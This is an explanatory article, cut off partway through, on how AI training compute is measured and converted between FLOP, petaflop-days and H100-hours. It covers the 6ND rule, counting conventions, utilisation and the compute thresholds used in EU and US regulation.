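# Measuring the training compute of AI systems in FLOP, petaflop-days and H100-hours

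## What training compute is and the units used for it

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model. It is stated as a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP), as the same count in a larger unit (petaflop-days), or as time on a particular chip, most often NVIDIA's H100. Researchers use it to compare models of different designs and ages, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. Converting between chip time and FLOP is simple arithmetic, but it requires a few facts about the chip and how heavily it was used, which published figures often omit.

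A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model does its task well. For a language model, the task is mostly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes training on a single chip as a loop of three steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors to find how to change each weight to reduce them. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, says the backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

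Almost all of this arithmetic is "just multiplying big tables of numbers together", as the physicist Anthony Aguirre put it in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* An accelerator is a processor built for that job. It does hundreds of thousands of multiplications and additions at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and a large training run spreads its work over many thousands of them.

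People compare AI systems by training compute, though it is a crude measure, mainly because it tracks performance. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Training compute also varies enormously between systems. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of almost 10,000. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add some practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. It also rises with the cost of the run, so rules based on it mostly don't affect small developers.

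The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Even defenders of the proxy make fairly modest claims for it. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter that triggers closer examination, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, accepts it only until better measures of capability mature.

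### A quantity and a speed

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of decimal notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Multiplying that speed by the chip's running time gives the total FLOP. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, the H100's predecessor, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week at that speed, it does 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

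The abbreviations for compute are easy to confuse because they sound the same and differ only in the case of one letter. By one common convention, "FLOPs" with a small s is the plural and refers to a quantity of operations, while "FLOPS" with a capital S means operations per second. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, explains this distinction and warns that mixing the terms leads to errors of a factor of ten or more. Not every source follows the convention. NVIDIA's H100 specifications use both "teraFLOPS" and "teraFLOPs" for speeds. Usage also varies for larger units. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* uses "petaFLOP" for a quantity, a quadrillion operations, while AIwire's *AI Exascale* (2024), written for the supercomputing trade, defines an "exaFLOP" as a quintillion operations per second.

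The September 2024 ABC News story mistook a total for a rate. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The story gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", or 100 septillion "calculations each second". All the world's computers together are far slower than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At their 8-bit peak, 15 million H100s would do about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, some 3,000 times too few, but they would complete a total of 10^26 operations in under an hour. Tulane University's copy of the story has a corrected wording, in which the 100 septillion are the calculations needed to train a system.

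Specialists also confuse totals with rates. The policy paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in "floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)" and then discusses thresholds of 10^24 to 10^26, which only make sense as totals. Some legal thresholds are rates, however. Heim and Koessler point out that the same US order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

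*How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by always writing "FLOPs/s" for speeds. Heim and Koessler also drop the plural s, writing FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the speed. When a text does neither, readers can usually tell which is meant from the size of the number. A single chip's speed today is around 10^15 FLOP/s, and anything above 10^24 has to be a total.

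### Number formats, peak rates and utilisation

Converting chip time to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format, and the fraction of that speed the training run achieved.

A number format specifies what each bit in a number represents. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the position of the point, and 23 for the digits. Shorter formats keep fewer digits, so each number is less precise, but it takes up less memory and the chip can process more of them at once. Halving the length from 16 bits (BF16 or FP16) to eight (FP8) halves the storage and doubles the speed, as NVIDIA (2022) explained when it introduced the H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. A FLOP total does not show which format was used, because multiplying two 8-bit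 numbers counts as one operation, the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

The peak rate is the highest speed a chip could reach in a given number format, and it is calculated rather than measured in a test. The main version of the H100, called SXM, has 528 Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying and adding blocks of numbers. In 16-bit formats, each core can do 1,024 operations per clock cycle, and the chip runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. In 8-bit formats, the peak is about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. A cheaper version, which plugs into a standard PCIe slot, is about a quarter slower, so the term "H100" is slightly ambiguous.

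NVIDIA's product page lists higher speeds for the H100, at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, these figures assume sparsity, and the speeds without it are half as high. Sparsity here means that two of every four weights in a model are zero. The chip skips the zeros, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Ordinary training has no such pattern of zeros, so the lower, "dense" figures are the ones to use.

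This trap is worse than most because 1,979 is a correct number in the wrong row. It is the doubled figure for 16-bit and the true figure for 8-bit. MIDAS's *Computing Fundamentals*, a teaching text for researchers, gives the H100 "roughly 2,000 TFLOPS at FP16", twice what the chip can do in training. (It then divides 100 trillion operations by that speed and gets 50 seconds. The answer is a twentieth of a second, which says something about how easily these prefixes go wrong.)

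No training run reaches its chips' peak rate. Utilisation, often called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the rate at which a run performs the operations that training the model mathematically requires, divided by the combined peak rate of all the chips in use. Part of the shortfall comes from moving data. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so to keep its arithmetic circuits busy in 16-bit it must do roughly 300 operations for every byte it reads. Multiplying large matrices meets that condition, but many of the smaller steps in a model do not. Chips also spend time waiting for results from other chips, over connections slower than their own memory. Even before those losses, H100s can usually reach only 80–85% of the claimed peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*. Whole training runs achieve well below that, and 40% is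 a common working assumption.

### Converting between the units

A chip-hour is one hour of one accelerator's time, whether the chip is calculating or waiting. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, gives the example of 128 Google TPUs running for two days, which is 256 chip-days, or 6,144 chip-hours. Chip-hours alone are an incomplete measure of arithmetic because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI compares this to giving a distance as "three days' travel" without saying whether the traveller has a horse or a car. An H100-hour at least specifies the chip. The H100 became the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Newer NVIDIA chips have since largely displaced it, but people still convert them into H100-equivalents.

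A petaflop-day is the number of operations that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. It measures an amount of computation rather than time, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. Some authors round the petaflop-day up to 10^20 FLOP, which adds 16%.

At its 16-bit peak, one H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A petaflop-day therefore takes about 24 H100-hours at peak and about 61 at 40% utilisation. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so it halves both figures.

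| Amount of training compute | Petaflop-days | H100-hours, 16-bit, at peak | H100-hours, 16-bit, at 40% | H100-hours, 8-bit, at peak | H100-hours, 8-bit, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.041 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP | 1 | 24.3 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 30.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 116,000 | 2.8 million | 7.0 million | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (2023 US order) | 1.16 million | 28 million | 70 million | 14 million | 35 million |
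| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5.8 million | 140 million | 351 million | 70 million | 175 million |

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest whose size is publicly known. The H100-hours figure given here for Grok 4 was converted from the FLOP estimate, not measured from the time xAI used.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies 2.4 million H100-hours a day. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days of 16-bit training, or 15 days of 8-bit training. Chip-hours also have a market price, so *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) uses the H100 to calculate what a developer would have to spend to cross each threshold.

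In each row of the table, the H100-hours vary by a factor of five for the same FLOP total. If a report gives "10 million H100-hours" without the number format and utilisation, the FLOP total could still vary over most of that fivefold range.

### Three questions behind a comparison

Someone who asks which of two models took more compute may want to know which required more arithmetic, which used more hardware, or which is likely to be more capable. The answer can differ among these three questions.

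Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, one in 16-bit and the other in 8-bit. They have done the same amount of arithmetic if every operation counts equally whatever its precision, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But the first developer has used 7 million H100-hours and the second 3.5 million, so the first run costs more and occupies its cluster for longer. If the second developer's utilisation were 20% instead, both runs would use the same number of H100-hours, and the amount of arithmetic would not change.

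A FLOP total is less definite than it looks because it depends on how the developer counts. The developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design (roughly six per parameter per token of training text) or estimate it from chip time, and must also decide which of the many computations around a training run to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of open guidelines for making these choices.

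Training compute is even less directly related to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training used little compute, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest problems of a mathematics test called MATH rose from 50% to 95%. Some of that gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering, which does not count as training compute. Even so, a reader who knew only the two training compute totals would have expected the models to be fairly similar.

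Regulators mostly care about capability and the harm that might come with it. They set their thresholds in operations because a developer can estimate the operation count before there is a model to test.

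## Counting operations: FLOP totals and petaflop-days

Two numbers are enough for a good estimate of a language model's training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

The usual rule for estimating training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion active parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the version of the rule that most later work uses. Papers differ in what they add to this approximation or leave out, so two careful counts of the same training run can differ by a third, and sometimes by a factor of two.

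### Where the six comes from

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results, which takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. All 1,000 outputs take about two million operations, or two per weight. The forward pass through a model with N weights therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

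The backward pass does two calculations of that size in every layer. The first gives how much the error would change if each weight changed, and the second gives the same for each of the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the previous layer's backward pass uses the second result. Epoch AI puts each calculation at roughly the same number of FLOP as the forward pass. The backward pass then takes 4N FLOP per token, the two passes together take 6N, and multiplying by the number of tokens, D, gives 6ND.

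This skips a few details. The first layer doesn't need the second calculation because no layer comes before it, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) adjusts its count for this. Updating the weights also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ideal batch for their largest models was one to two million tokens, so the extra arithmetic per token is negligible.

However, the factor for the backward pass has varied. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on training text models with less compute, assumes that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass. This gives 4ND instead of 6ND, so readers must multiply ELECTRA's totals by 1.5 before comparing them with most others.

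The rule also assumes that each token uses each counted weight exactly once. Some image models apply the same small set of weights at many positions in a picture, so Epoch AI recommends counting their connections instead of their parameters. In Google's T5 language model, each token passes through only half of the model, because one half reads text and the other writes it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, therefore counts three operations per parameter per token for T5 and six for GPT-3.

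### Choices that change the count

Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Some authors count that instruction as one operation, which halves the total. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, this is the most common source of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers. Chip makers count the instruction as two operations when they state peak speeds, so anyone who divides a halved count by a datasheet speed will conclude that the chips were half as busy as they were. Epoch AI counts two for this reason, but it warns that some profilers (programs that count a model's operations automatically) count one. *Nüwa* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, also counts one and describes this as standard.

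Readers can often tell which convention a paper used by checking its figures against 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists an image model with 86.6 million parameters that represents each picture as 197 tokens, so a forward pass should take about 34 billion FLOP. The paper's table gives 17.63 billion, about half that, so it evidently counts each multiply-add as one operation.

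For mixture-of-experts models, N should be the number of active parameters. These models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The weights that a token skips require no arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. With the active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Using all the parameters gives 7.2 × 10^25, which is 21 times too high and wrongly puts the estimate above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

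Papers also differ on whether N includes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Looking up an entry takes no arithmetic, so there is a good case for leaving this table out. But the model's output step uses a table of the same size to compute a score for every possible next token, and that takes a full matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left out both tables. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model, includes both. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) leaves out the input table and includes the output one. This count is the closest to the arithmetic the chips do.

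The two tables are a small part of a large model but can be nearly all of a very small one. One model that Kaplan and colleagues tested had two layers and represented each token with 128 numbers. By their formulas, it has about 390,000 parameters outside the embedding table and 6.4 million in it, and the output step alone takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as their 2N estimate. This matters because researchers fit scaling laws to small models and then extend them to large ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites leaving out the embeddings as one of the main reasons published laws disagree.

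An error of a constant factor in the count is harmless for some purposes. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for scaling-law methods, counts forward and backward passes for its language models. For its models that combine images and text, it describes multiplying the FLOP of the forward pass alone by the number of training examples. Those totals would be too low by a factor of three, but the error would be the same for every image-text model, so it would not change the slope of the law fitted to them. It would make compute comparisons between the image-text models and the language models wrong by the same factor.

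### Long texts and repeated work

The 2N for the forward pass covers only multiplication by weights. Language models also use attention. In every layer, the model compares each token with every earlier one and mixes in information from those that match it best. This uses no extra weights, and the number of operations it takes per token grows with the length of the text.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote the forward pass with attention as

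2N + 2 × layers × text length × width

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In the standard design N is about 12 × layers × width², so attention increases the total by a fraction equal to the text length divided by 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues trained on texts of 1,024 tokens and mostly studied models wide enough for this fraction to be small, so they dropped the term.

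Texts have become much longer since then. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The weights take 45.0 billion FLOP per token and attention takes 12.9 billion, for a total of 57.9 billion. Attention adds 29% to the simple count. At 131,072 tokens, the same formula would give 206 billion FLOP per token for attention, more than four times the figure for the weights.

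That formula itself overcounts somewhat. Its attention term is twice the one in Kaplan and colleagues' formula because it counts every pair of tokens in the text. A model that predicts the next token compares each token only with those before it, so it needs about half of those comparisons. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes the same doubled term, which is common in utilisation calculations, from the paper on Google's PaLM model.

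The compute used for attention depends on how far back each token attends, which can be less than the full sequence length. Developers often pack several short documents into one long sequence. Reflection's engineers stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, so attention made up only about 2% of Beam's pretraining arithmetic, and they left it out of their count.

Some operations that chips perform during training are repeats. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. A developer who is short of memory can discard most of these results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Doing this throughout the model amounts to a second forward pass and raises the arithmetic from 6N to 8N FLOP per token, or by a third.

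Counts usually leave recomputation out. *Cerebras-GPT* calls what remains "Algorithmic FLOPs", meaning the operations the training method requires regardless of how the software carries it out. *Innata-0* (2026), a report on a video generation system, also excludes padding, the filler that makes sequences the same length. The main argument for excluding recomputation is that it depends on the hardware. If two developers train identical models on identical text, their totals should match even if one had chips with less memory. Recomputation can also vary between stages of one model's training. Beam needed none in pretraining but full recomputation in the later reinforcement learning on long texts.

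DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), instead reports the operations actually performed, including padding and recomputation, and says that recomputation increased compute by 33%. Published totals for Gopher therefore vary. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinchilla paper gives two other figures, 5.76 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^23, and attributes their difference to a slightly more accurate calculation. The highest of the three totals is 25% above the lowest, even though DeepMind published the model's size and the number of training tokens.

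### GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 as worked examples

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,650 petaflop-days. In its paper, OpenAI starts from a more exact 174.6 billion parameters and gets 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop-days. It ignores attention, on the grounds that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the compute in the models it compares.

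The Chinchilla paper includes a systematic test of the shortcut. DeepMind's researchers added up the operations in every part of six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and divided the results by 6ND. The ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.10, and the largest model had the lowest. (Their N includes the embedding tables, which is why even the smallest model came out close.)

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) did a similar check on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The model has 405 billion parameters, all active. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference is only about 6% because most of the training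 used texts of around 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000.

Both totals are well above 10^25, so the correction does not change Llama's position under the AI Act. The same 6% would push a model with a simple count of 9.5 × 10^24 over the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 6ND for most purposes, and a finer formula if 6ND disagrees markedly with an estimate from the hardware. They warn that developers would need the finer formula if they began training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

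### The petaflop-day

OpenAI introduced the petaflop-day to AI in its May 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. To plot the training compute of well-known AI systems on one chart, OpenAI counted operations where it could. For the image model ResNet, for example, it took the published figure of 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image, doubled it to get FLOP, and tripled that to include the backward pass. It then multiplied by 1.2 million images and 128 passes through them, which gives about 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three.

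*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calls the petaflop-day a "mental convenience" in a footnote, and the unit's size suited the systems of the time. The image classifier AlexNet, from 2012, took about 0.005 petaflop-days to train, and large projects between 2014 and 2016 took 0.1 to 10. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, the highest on the paper's chart, took about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, or a little under 2,000 petaflop-days.

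In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, stated their scaling laws in petaflop-days. The GPT-3 paper from the same year lists training compute in both petaflop-days and FLOP. By 2022, Google and DeepMind were using plain FLOP in powers of ten. The Chinchilla paper states its compute budgets that way, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest PaLM model at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's database also uses FLOP, as do the legal thresholds in the EU and the 2023 US executive order.

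The reasons for the switch from petaflop-days to FLOP are partly guesswork, because nobody announced it. Using FLOP certainly saves a step. The 6ND rule gives an answer in FLOP and datasheets give speeds in FLOP per second, so anyone who wants petaflop-days has to divide by 8.64 × 10^19 at the end. Petaflop-days also became too small a unit for models, whose totals now run to six or seven digits. The unit still appears occasionally. For example, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports petaflop-days, calculated from 6ND and citing Kaplan and colleagues.

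Because a petaflop-day is a fixed number of FLOP, switching between them changes nothing of substance. Kaplan and colleagues' law for the loss (a model's average prediction error) shows this clearly:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. In FLOP, C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 and the exponent is still 0.050. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4% in either unit. If a FLOP count uses the wrong parameters or leaves out attention, converting it to petaflop-days leaves the percentage error unchanged.

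The remaining advantage of petaflop-days is readability. The US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.16 million petaflop-days, and the EU's 10^25 is about 116,000. A reader who isn't used to exponents can see that 1.16 million is ten times 116,000, but may think 10^26 is only slightly more than 10^25.

A post on an online forum proposed an alternative unit, the "mol FLOP", which is a FLOP total divided by Avogadro's number (roughly 6 × 10^23, the number of particles in a mole). GPT-3 would come to about half a mol FLOP. If each operation were a water molecule, that would be about two teaspoons of water. One commenter replied that petaflop-days had never caught on and wanted a name for 10^20 FLOP, which would put modern models between 100,000 and 10 million units. This drew the objection that numbers in that range are also abstract, and that a useful unit has to be imaginable. Another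 view was that H100-hours were better than both mol FLOP and petaflop-days.

The table gives the same six totals in each unit. The H100-hours are conversions that assume 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision, and most of these systems were trained on other chips.

| Model | FLOP | Petaflop-days | Mol FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 0.0054 | 0.0000008 | 0.33 |
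| The first Transformer (2017) | 7.7 × 10^18 | 0.089 | 0.000013 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 0.52 | 220,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29,000 | 4.2 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 440,000 | 63 | 27 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | 830 | 351 million |

Mol FLOP gives the most manageable numbers for recent models, but hardly anyone knows the unit. In an earlier forum discussion, a reader had to ask whether "moles" of FLOP meant the unit from chemistry. Of the three alternatives to plain FLOP, H100-hours give the largest numbers, but they are probably the easiest to picture because people can rent an H100 by the hour. The petaflop-day made the figures of 2018 easy to read. There is little reason to prefer it for those of 2026, because its numbers are less manageable than those in mol FLOP and it is harder to picture than H100-hours.

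### The case for counting operations

A FLOP count does not depend on the chip. *ELECTRA* gives this as its reason for measuring compute in FLOP, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, calls it an appealing property, although it also notes that FLOP has no formal, universal definition. A count for GPT-3 from 2020 means the same today, and a total for a model trained on Google's TPUs is directly comparable with one for a model trained on NVIDIA's GPUs. (Whether an operation in a low-precision format should count as much as one in a high-precision format is a separate dispute.)

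A developer can also do the calculation before training begins, because it chooses N and D in advance. It can estimate compute from hardware in advance too, but it has to guess how efficiently the chips will run. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information, because an estimate from chip time usually requires an assumption about utilisation.

The count matters more in scaling laws, which developers use to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Under the 6ND rule, doubling N with C fixed means halving D. *Resolving Discrepancies* states the problem in this form, as finding the N that gives the lowest error when D equals C/6N.

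DeepMind's researchers tested two ways of dividing a budget of 10^21 FLOP between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues' law put the best size at 4.68 billion parameters, and one of DeepMind's own methods put it at 2.86 billion. The researchers trained two models of about those sizes with the same number of FLOP, so the smaller one was trained on more text, and it ended up with the lower error. If the budget had been in chip-hours, the result would have depended partly on how well each model ran on DeepMind's hardware, and someone with newer chips would have had to repeat the experiment.

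### What a count leaves out

Outsiders often cannot do the calculation because the developer has not published N or D. Erben and colleagues observe that developers may regard both as trade secrets, but that figures on hardware use are usually less sensitive. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test results. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would produce the new model's score. Using these estimates to study how compute affects scores would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

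A FLOP count is also a poor guide to how long the work takes, because it leaves out the time chips spend fetching numbers from memory or waiting for one another. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues criticised researchers for treating FLOP as a measure of efficiency. They compared deeper and wider versions of an image model. A version with 48 layers looked clearly better than a wide one with about the same FLOP, but its advantage was no longer clear when they compared the models by speed. A chip has to compute the layers one after another, but it can do the work within a wide layer all at once. They also cite a technique that splits large tables of weights into smaller ones. It can cut a model's FLOP by 75% and still make the model slower on a GPU, because GPU software handles one large multiplication better than several small ones.

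Dehghani and colleagues also objected to using speed as the only measure, because it depends on software and hardware as well as on the model. They wanted researchers to report FLOP, speed and the number of parameters together. *The Framework Tax* (2023), on the gap between efficiency in research and in deployed systems, likewise says that FLOP counts often predict real-world efficiency poorly.

Much of that evidence comes from small models, and engineers put far more effort into making the largest training runs efficient. The problem seems to persist in those runs, based on the figures for Beam. Reflection's engineers measured utilisation using 6N FLOP per token at every stage. It was 21% in steady pretraining, 13.7% in a later stage with a 32,000-token context (the longest stretch of text the model handles at once), and 7.7% with a 512,000-token context. Each counted operation therefore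 took almost three times as long in the last stage as in pretraining.

Those percentages reflect more than efficiency. The count omits attention, so some of the apparent slowdown is probably uncounted work, and according to the report, the measurements cover different periods and phases. Even so, two stages with equal FLOP totals would have needed very different amounts of chip time, which matters to anyone estimating time or cost.

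Training speed can also change without changing the operation count. While working on Beam's pretraining, the engineers replaced a small routine that was slowing communication between the chips. This made each training step 10% faster and left 6ND unchanged. Breakdowns do not affect the count either. Pretraining occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work, and 1.7 days when the engineers used the cluster for something else.

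Regulators have to check what a developer tells them, which gives them their own reason to look at the hardware. For regulation in general, Erben and colleagues recommend starting from the hardware. That method works for any kind of training and lets the developer keep the model's design secret. They recommend counting from parameters when the rules treat some training techniques differently from others, because records of chip use can't show which operations belong to which technique.

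## Chip-hours and how they become FLOP

The hardware method for estimating training compute starts from the number of chips and how long they ran:

FLOP = chips × hours × peak rate × utilisation

Peak rates are in FLOP per second, so the hours must be converted to seconds. The chip's datasheet gives the peak rate, but outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

Epoch AI gives a worked example for ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an NVIDIA chip two generations older than the H100). Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

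2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Two of the four inputs are guesses, though reasonable ones for a large company in 2020. Some estimates rest on worse guesses. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's Tensor Cores. Epoch AI says those two unknowns could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

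### What a chip-hour records

Chip-hours often measure only how long chips were reserved. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a 2026 guide for governments, lists about 258,048 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that complies with US export rules. The same table gives 512 chips and three weeks, and 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours is exactly 258,048. The figure therefore counts every chip for every hour of the three weeks, whether or not it was in use.

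On a large cluster, interruptions waste some of that time. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, and faulty hardware caused most of the other 419. The chips work in step, so one broken GPU can force the whole job to restart. Even so, Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

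Reflection lost more time on Beam. Pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours, but only about 2.5 million of those contributed to the finished model. A report could give either number as "the chip-hours used for pretraining".

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. It also gives a rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which multiplied by 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the rate instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the figure leaves out any time lost to failures. That loss may have been small, since DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips and says it never had to roll the training back to an earlier point.

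### Measuring utilisation

The utilisation in the formula is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations the model requires. Developers calculate it from the time a training step takes. In its instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA multiplies the number of text sequences in a batch by the FLOP per sequence, then divides by the step time, the number of GPUs and the peak rate of one GPU. The FLOP per sequence is calculated from the model's design, so MFU depends on the same counting choices as 6ND (six operations per active parameter per token), including how to count attention.

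*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, gives two MFU values for the same run: 43.7% if the attention count includes every pair of tokens, and 38.9% if it includes only the necessary half.

Hardware utilisation, unlike MFU, counts all the operations the chips performed, including recomputation. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling training systems, reports hardware utilisation of 57.8% and MFU of 46.2% for Google's PaLM training run on 6,144 TPUs. *MLSYSIM* attributes the gap to recomputation and to communication between the two halves of the cluster. Communication is a doubtful explanation, because time spent waiting for the network lowers both measures in the same proportion. Recomputation probably accounts for nearly all of the gap.

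Using the 57.8% in the formula would give the number of operations Google's chips performed, which is 25% more than the model required and isn't comparable with a 6ND count.

Measured MFU varies a lot between large runs:

- GPT-3 (2020) was at about 25%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected in its guide to estimating compute.
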